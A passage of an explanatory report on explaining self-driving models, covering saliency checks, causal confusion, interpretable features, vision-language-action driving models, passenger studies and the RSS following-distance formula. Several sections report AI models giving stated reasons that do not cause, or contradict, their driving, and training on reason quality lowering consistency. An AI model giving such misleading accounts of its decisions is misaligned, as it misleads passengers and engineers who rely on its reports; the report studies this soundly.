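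The best evidence that these pictures help people comes from a test using a model with a known fault. The model judges from a photograph whether a car can turn right, and participants did not know that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. According to slides from Valeo (2025), the car-parts supplier whose researchers developed OCTET, 13 of the 20 people who saw counterfactual images found the fault, compared with none of the 20 who saw no explanations. The first group also predicted the model's answers on new images more accurately (70% against 52%). The groups were small, but the difference in how many people found the fault is hard to attribute to chance.

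A newer method could make such faults harder to find. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) directs the search towards features that are causally relevant to the label, such as the content of a road sign. The edited images probably look more sensible as a result, but if a model does stop for the van's shadow, the engineer needs an image in which the shadow changes.

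### Rerunning the scene many times

The engineer can also change events instead of pixels. In the simplest version, she runs the planner in a simulated copy of the street, 100 times with the pedestrian and 100 times without, slightly varying everyone else's movements, and counts how often it brakes. If it brakes in 97 runs with the pedestrian and four without, the pedestrian accounts for nearly all the braking. Deleting one road user at a time misses cases in which either of two would have been enough to make the car brake, and checking every pair among 20 road users takes 190 comparisons.

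*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that keeps all the vehicles in the scene and varies what they do. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain why, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 futures, drawing a destination and path for every other vehicle from the prediction software's probabilities. The car changes lanes in only some of these futures.

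CEMA then describes each future with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 slows down", and fits a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

Here *P* is the probability of the lane change, and each *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The features with the largest weights *β* are the proposed causes. To find which of the planner's objectives favored the lane change, CEMA subtracts the average rewards in the futures without the lane change from those in the futures with it. In this scenario the largest difference was in the time needed to reach the destination, and the other vehicle's slowing down was among the main external causes.

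Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios and found that its answers agreed with explanations written by the planner's own developers. It still identified the main causes in a version with 20 vehicles and 180 features. The ranking also remained stable with far fewer than 100 futures and when the researchers made the other vehicles' predicted behaviour much more random.

However, the regression measures association rather than causation. A vehicle that is about to turn right nearly always slows down first, so the method can't cleanly separate the effect of the turning from that of the slowing. In these tests, the planner also had complete and correct information about the other vehicles' positions and speeds, so an error like the one in Tempe, where the software kept discarding the pedestrian's history, could not have occurred. The tests therefore don't show whether CEMA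 would find such an error.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

Heat maps are easy to believe when they highlight the objects a person would have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps each time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should change completely.

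When the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, the plain gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the network's internal pattern detectors. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the image, so a map that outlines a pedestrian can seem to show that the network recognised her, whether or not it did.

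PilotNet's mask has a similar weakness because it uses only the five convolutional layers, not the three later layers that turn the patterns into a steering angle. If an engineer replaced the weights in those three layers with random numbers, the car would steer nonsensically, but the mask for a given image would stay the same. The mask shows where the network responds strongly, and only the pixel-shifting experiment connected those regions to the steering.

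Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) write in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* that Grad-CAM passes tests from earlier work and provides "true interpretability". But passing the randomisation check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong object. Their maps also combine the predicted action and the predicted reason for it in equal parts, so a bright region may have influenced only the reason.

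The network's design can also distort a map. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the image-processing layers in GTRS can strongly highlight the centre of the picture, which may hide the real signal. On a straight road, the car ahead is usually in the centre, so the error would look like a good explanation.

### Causal confusion

A heat map can also accurately show what a network relies on when the network has learned to rely on the wrong thing. In imitation learning, a network can learn to predict the human driver's braking from anything that reliably accompanies it, including its effects. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal confusion. In their example, the camera can see a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

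Suppose the recordings contain ten images a second, each braking episode lasts three seconds and the light comes on one image late. A network that only copies the light is right in 29 of the 30 braking images, or 97%. When the network drives, no human presses the brake first, so the light never comes on and the car never starts to brake. A saliency map would correctly highlight the light, but the engineer would have to recognise that the light is a bad reason to brake.

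Developers could cover the light, but some by-products are harder to remove. A driver who is stationary in one image is nearly always stationary in the next, so a network that imitates drivers can learn to stay stopped because it is already stopped. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn call this the inertia problem. The link that Motzkus and Bernhard found between a car close ahead and the traffic-light score is a related shortcut, although in that case the red light has often caused the other car to stop.

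### Features inside an end-to-end model

Heat maps show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network has made of them. To find that out, Motzkus and Bernhard examined the point in GTRS just before it scores a candidate path, where the model has condensed the scene and the path into a list of numbers, *x*. Any one of these numbers may respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites *x* as a list *z* of 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. The autoencoder learns by minimising

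$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2$$

where the matrix *D* turns the features back into the original numbers. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the scenes in which it was most active. To measure its influence on a score *f<sub>h</sub>*, they replaced its value with its average and recorded how far the score moved:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\right|\,\right]$$

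This is much like Kim and Canny's masking test, applied to an internal feature instead of a patch of the image.

A feature can be strongly active and still count against the path the model chooses. In one scene, this happened with a feature for the yellow markings at left turns, because the chosen path went straight on. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in the distance, type or colour they responded to. These features had much more influence on the collision scores of paths that would probably have hit that car, as they should.

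They then tried to improve the driving by setting three features to zero in every scene. One of them seemed to have a harmful influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The test used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, and the combined result is its Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

| Measure (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
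|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

A developer would start with the original model, which has no autoencoder and scored 0.524. The improvement over that model is therefore 0.069, somewhat smaller than it appears from the table.

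It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right features, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the effect of switching off three features at random. A different autoencoder with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with nothing switched off, so some of the gain might come from disturbing the network in any way. The modified model also made 16% less progress, choosing moderate paths within its lane over faster, riskier ones. That may well be better driving, but a more cautious setting might have achieved something similar. The experiment could not show whether the traffic-light shortcut can be repaired, because the traffic-light score was almost perfect to begin with.

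### Training a model to be easier to read

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn changed the training instead. They started from TCP, an existing model that drives with a single front camera, and added a term that rewards its internal detectors for responding to different parts of the image:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l} \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here *ŝ* is the response of detector *l* at position (*i*, *j*), scaled so that each detector's total response across positions is limited. If all the detectors peak at the same spot, only one counts there, so the loss is lower when they peak at different spots.

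In CARLA, a driving simulator, the average driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on one set of routes, and the share of each route completed rose from 88% to 98%. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the new model scored 70.7, compared with 58.6 for the researchers' own reproduction of TCP, and came fourth of 31 entries. Stop-sign violations on the first set of routes rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. The researchers attribute this to the older model's slower driving, which let it meet the simulator's stopping rule by accident more often.

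The evidence that the model became easier to interpret is weaker. In one simulated town, the heat maps covered 30% of the area of relevant objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area fell on those objects, the same as before. The amount of highlighting also explains less than a third as much of the variation in one of the model's two steering signals as it did in TCP, based on squaring the paper's correlations of 0.122 for the new model and −0.223 for TCP. The paper claims that it explains three times as much. For the other steering signal, the highlighting explains more of the variation than it did in TCP, but still only about 3%.

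The driving and the coverage of the maps both improved after the same change in training, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. More varied detectors might improve the driving even if nobody could interpret them.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues trained a model to predict reasons directly. They used 22,835 dashcam images that human annotators had labelled with four possible actions and 21 possible reasons, and fed the predicted action into the part of the network that predicts the reason. The model scored 0.487 on a joint measure that requires a correct action paired with a correct reason, against 0.462 for an earlier model. In a separate experiment, the score for reasons alone was 0.542 when the network received predicted actions and 0.607 when it received the true ones.

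These scores measure agreement with the annotators. An annotator who looks at a photograph can say what would justify stopping, but not what made this network predict a stop. A model could therefore achieve a perfect score by learning which reasons people usually give for each action. (Reasons in full sentences raise the same problem.)

### Tests on real cars

Reading intermediate outputs is the method with the clearest public record of use on real cars. Investigators relied on it after the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Bojarski and colleagues ran their saliency method live on the computer in NVIDIA's test car, but *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) still describes PilotNet as a research software system.

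The other experiments were not run on roads. Kim and Canny used recordings, as did Motzkus and Bernhard. The counterfactual-image studies explained models that label single pictures. CEMA and the model with more varied detectors ran in simulators. None of these studies tested a robotaxi in commercial service, although companies may use such methods internally without publishing the results.

A robotaxi company could try these methods on its own logs without any risk to passengers. To check whether their answers are faithful, it would need cases with a known cause. Its engineers could plant a fault, such as a tendency to brake for shadows, in an offline copy of the driving software, then count how often a colleague who doesn't know about the fault finds it using each method.

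## Explanations in words and their effect on passengers

A passenger whose car has just braked hard would find a sentence such as "Stopping for a pedestrian" more useful than a heat map. Such sentences also help engineers, who can search a million of them for the word "pedestrian". Several driving models now generate explanations like this along with the path. But pedestrians are a common reason for stopping, so a model could produce the right sentence on the 25 mph street even if it braked because of the van's shadow.

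### From captions to models that drive

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues presented BDD-X, a collection of nearly 7,000 annotated driving videos. Annotators watched the videos as a driving instructor might and described what the driver did and why, for about 26,000 actions. The researchers then trained a caption generator alongside a controller, a network that predicted the car's speed and steering. In one version, the two had separate attention maps, and a training penalty kept the maps similar so that the captions would describe the parts of the image that the controller used. They called an explanation without such a link to the controller a rationalisation.

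The link between the caption and the controller's decision is fairly loose. If a pedestrian and a van's shadow fall in the same highlighted patch, the controller may use the shadow while the caption mentions the pedestrian. The annotators also had not been driving, so they could only infer the driver's reason from the video.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, recorded drivers who commented aloud as they drove. Its LINGO-1 model (2023) produced commentary but did not control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) did both, accepted typed instructions such as "turn left", and was tested on public roads.

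Waymo's research model EMMA (2024), built on Google's Gemini, outputs everything as text, including the path, which is a list of coordinates. It first generates a description of the scene, a list of critical objects, what those objects are doing, and a decision such as slowing down, and then the coordinates. Waymo reported that this intermediate text improved path prediction by 6.7%. Most of the gain came from the critical objects and the decision, and the scene description made no real difference.

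EMMA generates its output in order, so the coordinates can depend on the words before them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes other designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features but the path does not explicitly depend on the text. In such a model the text cannot cause the manoeuvre, though it may still describe the scene well.

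### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo models, so researchers can test claims about them. These vision-language-action models take in images and text and output text and a path. NVIDIA described the design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced the March 2026 release of Alpamayo 1.5, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* gives 4 August as the release date for the weights of the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super.

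Each training example is a video clip with a written reason for the driver's decision. An annotator starts at a keyframe, usually half a second before the recorded car changes its behaviour, and lists anything in the preceding two seconds that could matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. After making this list, she watches the next six seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed set of options, and writes a sentence that connects the decision to items on her list. This order stops her from citing something the driver could not yet have seen.

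There are 700,000 such clips, and people checked or wrote only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. In NVIDIA's evaluation, these structured reasons scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 also did the grading, which is some concern, but its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

On the road, the language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and then generates the reason, one word fragment at a time. A separate path generator starts from random accelerations and curvatures for 64 points, which cover 6.4 seconds of driving, and refines them in about ten steps:

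$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta \, v(a_t, o, R)$$

Here *a* is the draft path, *o* is the images and motion history, *R* is the reason, and *v* is a trained network that calculates how to adjust the draft. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that *v* reads the language model's stored internal values for the images, motion history and reason together, in every layer. The reason can therefore affect the path, but the formula doesn't require it to, because a network that learned to use *o* and ignore *R* would fit the same equation.

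Generating the text is the slowest part of the process. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s timing test, a 40-token reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each new path. A car at 25 mph moves about 80 centimetres in those 70 milliseconds.

### Rewarding agreement between words and motion

After the model had learned from examples, its reasons and paths still disagreed fairly often. In one case the reason described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates several reason-and-path pairs for the same scene, and training favours those whose reward *r* is above the group's average *r̄*.

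Part of the reward is a grade from 0 to 5, which another AI model gives by comparing the reason with the annotated one. Another part is a simple consistency check. A program converts the path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and works out from the text what the car was supposed to do. The score is 1 if the path and text match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program cannot interpret the text. A safety reward penalises dangerous paths.

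| Training | Grade of reason | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reason and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reason, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its stated reasons, their grade rose by almost half, but their consistency with its driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Anyone judging the model only by its explanations would have preferred the version whose explanations matched its driving least. A reward for consistency corrected this and also made the model's paths more accurate.

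But the check only tests whether the action described in the text matches the path, and ignores the reason given for it. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" get the same score if the car stops. NVIDIA also trained the model to increase the reported score, and the experiment used a small version with 0.5 billion parameters, whereas the released version 1.5 has 10 billion.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) replaces the matching rule with a trained critic called Pinocchio. The researchers trained a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios, giving equal weight to path accuracy, the critic's score and the format of the text. They compared the critic with two other rewards. One favors reasons from which the final path can be predicted, and the other substitutes different reasons to see what changes. Substitution comes closest to testing whether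 the stated reason affects the path. However, the researchers used Gemini to judge faithfulness in the final evaluation, and reading the reason and the path doesn't reveal what happened in between.

### Changing the reason

A researcher can test whether the path depends on the reason by keeping the images, changing the text and generating the path again. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler or a reason from another scene, negated it with a template, or had a language model rewrite it with a different decision (for instance, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right").

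Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the movement this caused. The results below cover three of the models on 349 recorded driving events and show the average distance in metres between the old path and the new one. For scale, the last row shows the result when the researchers blanked the cameras instead.

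| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Reason from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Reason negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed more when the text was missing than when it was wrong. The path apparently depends on having some text in that position, but only a little on what the text means. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another dataset, where changing its written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

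The meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's explanation does affect its path. Rewriting the stated decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because the average change along the path was only a fifth of what blanking the cameras caused. That comparison seems harsh, since blanking removes all the visual input and the edit changes one sentence. The more striking result is that deleting the reason had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. The correct reason adds almost nothing to what the path generator already gets from the images, even though a wrong one can pull the path off course.

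Two other studies of Alpamayo-1.5 reached opposite conclusions about whether its written reasons affect its driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the car's paths were nearly identical. They concluded that the text is "functionally decorative". In *VLADriveBench* (2026), inserted reasons for braking clearly slowed the car. On an empty city road in the CARLA simulator, the car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds with a false reason about another vehicle than with its own reasons. Steady braking of about 1.2 metres per second squared would have the same effect.

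*VLADriveBench* also includes an unplanned test, in which Alpamayo-1.5 tended to get stuck on an empty suburban road while its reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted a reason to accelerate, the model completed the route in every trial.

These results are hard to explain if the text has no effect on the path. *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that current models produce the reasoning in parallel with the path, although NVIDIA did not design Alpamayo to work that way. The scenes may explain part of the disagreement. On an empty simulated road, the images give the model little reason to choose one action over another, and a small effect of the text accumulates because the car acts on each new path. But *CausalDriveBench* found that the text had no influence on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration, including those without camera images, so the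 way each team inserted the text may also matter.

Both *VLADriveBench* and Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasons more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. The most likely explanation is the difference in their training: the released R1 learned only from examples, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning.

### Changing the scene

A model could act exactly as its text says and still give a false reason, if the text has little to do with what is on the road. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on about 20,000 questions about driving scenes. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 17 settings, including clean images, rain, darkness, camera faults and no image at all. Without an image, the models often still gave fluent, plausible answers, and their scores on the usual metrics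 sometimes barely fell. They could answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge of traffic, because "going ahead" is a good guess about most cars.

DriveBench tested only answers to questions, but Manalu and colleagues applied the same idea to models that drive. They erased an object mentioned in the model's stated reason and ran the whole model again. They located the object in every frame from every camera, removed it with an image-editing program and discarded pictures in which traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

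In these edited scenes, the new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging and much better than answering questions about absent pictures. However, the paths did not always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had given a stopped truck on the left as its reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, it gave a vehicle entering from the right as its reason to nudge left, yet the path stayed about the same, so the truck had not been necessary for the manoeuvre. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

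The test can expose a false reason but not an omitted one, because the researchers removed only objects that the model had mentioned. They also chose an editing program that erases an object's shadow and reflections along with it. To find an omitted reason for the stop on the 25 mph street, an engineer would have to remove the pedestrian from one picture and the van's shadow from another, even if the model had mentioned only the pedestrian.

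### When the words and the path agree

The simplest test changes nothing and compares the direction given in a model's stated reason with the model's path. When AutoVLA's reason specified going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both slightly worse than chance.

This measure probably overstates the contradiction between the Alpamayo models' stated reasons and their paths. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path's last point lay on, but many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are small nudges around an obstacle, after which the car may return to the middle of its lane. A bend in the road can also shift the car further sideways than the nudge does. At 11 metres per second, a car covers 70 metres in 6.4 seconds, and on a right-hand bend with a radius of one kilometre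 it ends up about 2.5 metres to the right of where it was heading. A half-metre nudge to the left on that bend would therefore count as a contradiction. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies how to check reasons against paths while the car drives, identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that the text often describes movement relative to the scene, while the path is a list of points.

AutoVLA's high agreement between words and motion doesn't make its reasons faithful either, because its path hardly changed when the researchers reversed those reasons. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and both the sentence and the path can follow that instruction without one causing the other. AutoVLA had the best agreement of the models tested but was among those that depended least on the meaning of their words. A company that reported only an agreement score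 would therefore give a misleading impression of how well its car's explanations reflect its driving decisions.

### Uses for an imperfect reason

Reasons that fail these tests can still improve the driving. On difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* had an average path error after six seconds of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for the same small model trained on paths alone (each figure is for the best of six predicted paths). On ordinary scenes with a known route, the difference was smaller, at 0.794 compared with 0.834.

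In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the model without them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA advertises as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario out of 75 and well within the margins of error. The distance driven per at-fault incident was practically unchanged.

Such improvements don't require the car to use the text while driving. Learning to name pedestrians may teach the network to represent them better, whether or not it outputs a sentence. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had almost no effect, which would fit this. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that developers may build faster models that keep the benefit of training on reasons but lose the reasons' faithfulness.

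Engineers can also use the text to see what a model has detected. If a reason mentions an animal when the road is empty, an engineer can spot in seconds a fault that would be tedious to find in a list of internal features. Alpamayo 2 Super can draw a box around the object it refers to, so the engineer can check that "the pedestrian" is the right one. Engineers can also search recordings for unusual reasons, or for cases where the reason doesn't match the path.

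NVIDIA goes further and suggests that these reasons help engineers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation. For that, an engineer would have to establish a causal link between the stated reason and the car's behaviour in that failure, and check which model produced the reason. NVIDIA presents the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super mainly as a development tool, from which companies can train smaller models for the car. If the large model generates a reason for a stop that a small model made, that reason is a separate interpretation of the stop. When the large model labels recordings, its input also includes the car's later path by default, so it generates its explanation from data that includes the outcome.

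On NVIDIA's own benchmark for the reasons models give, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 was not driving, so its higher score can only mean that its sentences were closer to the reference answers. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a driving model's stated reasons are the ones behind its decisions.

### What explanations do to the people in the car

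In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages on 64 people driving a simulated car that could brake by itself (*Why Did My Car Just Do That?*). Some heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and the rest heard neither. People preferred the "why" message on its own. Those who heard both messages drove most safely but had more negative feelings, and those who heard only the "how" message drove worst.

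Those participants were drivers who still had to steer. A robotaxi passenger can't improve the driving by understanding it, so the safety finding doesn't apply to her, although the preference for being given a reason might. The results also suggest that the most useful message isn't always the one people find most pleasant.

In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Omeiza, Kunze and colleagues had 39 people ride in a self-driving car in an immersive simulator. The car gave either vague or specific spoken explanations. For example, a vague explanation might mention a road user where a specific one mentions a cyclist. Both kinds helped people feel safer and less anxious to a similar degree, but the specific ones affected their wish to take over the driving.

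The group's follow-up paper, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), also with 39 participants, examined how passengers react when the car's perception is wrong. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, a passenger looking out of the window can notice the error when the car says "stopping for a cyclist" but not when it says "stopping for a road user". Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when there were few such errors, but more anxious when the explanations exposed many. A company that wanted calm passengers would therefore have a reason to keep its explanations vague when its cars' perception was poor.

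Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues found a related effect in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people. When they put errors into the car's explanations but kept its driving identical, people became less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving ability lower. The sample was larger than in the other experiments, so this is good evidence that passengers judge a car's driving partly by its explanations.

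That judgement is sensible if the wrong words come from the same faulty perception that guides the car, but not if a separate caption generator produced them. A fluent explanation could also make a passenger more confident in a car that drives badly, which is the opposite mistake and a more dangerous one.

Passengers may not need to be told why the car acts as it does. Gwangbin Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, drove people on real roads and used mixed reality to show them what the car was supposedly perceiving. Displaying the detected road users improved trust and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons. Robotaxis that show nearby cars and pedestrians on a screen offer something similar. None of these experiments followed regular robotaxi customers, who might value explanations at first but mute them after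 more rides.

### Trust and warranted trust

Most of these studies measured how people felt, and an explanation can raise trust whether or not the car is safe. Trust is warranted if the car is as reliable as the person believes. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the reliability of the automation. Someone who trusts too much might ride in a car she should avoid, and someone who trusts too little might drive home tired instead of using a safe one.

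To test calibration, an experiment needs cars of different quality. Suppose passengers rate their trust at 4 out of 7 in both a good car and a bad one, and explanations raise both ratings to 6. Passengers trust the cars more but are no better at telling which one to avoid. If the ratings instead move to 6 for the good car and 2 for the bad one, average trust hasn't changed, but the explanations have helped passengers tell the cars apart. Koo and colleagues could not test this because everyone had the same car. The experiments with perception errors come closer, since specific explanations gave passengers a way to notice bad perception.

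A passenger mostly needs to know what the car is doing, what will happen next and whether she should do anything, such as stay seated after the car stops in a live lane. The message "Waiting for a pedestrian" is good enough if there is a pedestrian and the car is waiting. She can check that by looking up, but she can't check whether the pedestrian is the reason the car is waiting, so the company should present the message only as a description. A crash record is much better evidence than an explanation for deciding whether to get in.

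An engineer needs to know the cause of the car's action because she will change the software based on it. She treats the car's explanation as a hypothesis and tests it by editing the text, editing the scene and replaying the log. For comparison, she also tries a paraphrase and several unchanged runs. If the car still brakes after she removes the pedestrian from the scene, she should not retrain the pedestrian detector just because the explanation mentioned a pedestrian.

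A crash investigator needs the explanation exactly as the car generated it, with a time stamp and the model version, alongside the sensor data and the planned path. An explanation that the company generates after the crash, using a model that has been given the outcome, could be plausible yet have played no part in the car's decision. Even the original explanation shows only what the model produced at that moment. Before quoting it as the reason for the crash, the investigator would want to know whether the model generated it before the path or in parallel with it, and whether the path depended on it.

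## Defining how the car is expected to drive

To judge whether the car on the 25 mph street braked early enough, an investigator needs a standard she can compare with the numbers in the log. "Drive carefully" is too vague, since two experts could watch the same video and disagree about whether the car did. Engineers have tried to replace it with formulas for safe distances, traffic laws written in logic, and simulated human drivers whose response the car has to match.

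### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

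RSS has five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not force its way through just because it has priority, it must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another one. The first of these rules becomes a minimum gap between the car and the vehicle in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

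Here *v<sub>r</sub>* is the speed of the self-driving car at the rear and *v<sub>f</sub>* is the speed of the car in front. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder. The hardest braking expected from the front car is *b<sub>f</sub>*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.9 metres while it responds and could reach 16.5 metres per second, from which it needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the minimum gap is 27.8 metres.

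If the gap falls below this minimum, the car has *ρ* seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, because each dangerous period begins at a safe gap and ends at a safe gap or a standstill. An engineer can check compliance from the logged speeds and gaps without knowing anything about the planner, so RSS is equally usable for an end-to-end model.

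The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b<sub>f</sub>*, and the rear car can't know what the front car's brakes are capable of. With the speeds, response time and acceleration unchanged, different assumptions about braking give very different gaps:

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13.8 m |
| 4 | 6 | 23.2 m |
| 4 | 8 | 27.8 m |
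| 4 | Unlimited | 41.9 m |
| 6 | 8 | 16.5 m |
| 8 | 8 | 10.8 m |

A developer could therefore shorten the required gap from 28 metres to 11 just by claiming better brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. If vehicles ahead were assumed to have unlimited braking, the car would have to treat every moving one as already stationary, which the researchers say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

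Weather changes the values too. If snow limits the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is on a clear patch and can brake at 8, the minimum gap is 62 metres. If snow limits both cars to 2, the gap is 20 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst-case distance would produce a car that nobody wants to use, and suggests dividing the conditions into narrow regions and proving safety in each. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead calculates the car's braking from the reported road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. Both approaches require the car to recognise the snow, so a perception error can invalidate the calculation.

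Applying the rule about limited visibility to the parked van requires another assumption, about how close and how fast a hidden pedestrian might reasonably appear. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car can do about 24 mph if it must be able to stop within 20 metres, but only about 10 mph if somebody might step out 5 metres ahead. The rule can be checked once someone has chosen that assumption, and the choice is largely a judgement about how slowly traffic should move past parked cars.

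A minimum distance also can't identify a car that stays much too far back. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind another vehicle. The system never hit the vehicle in front, but its median time gap while cruising was 8.5 seconds, or 128 metres at 15 metres per second. The assessment passed the system for competence and separately rated all its cruising gaps "Ultra-Conservative".

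### Traffic law in logic

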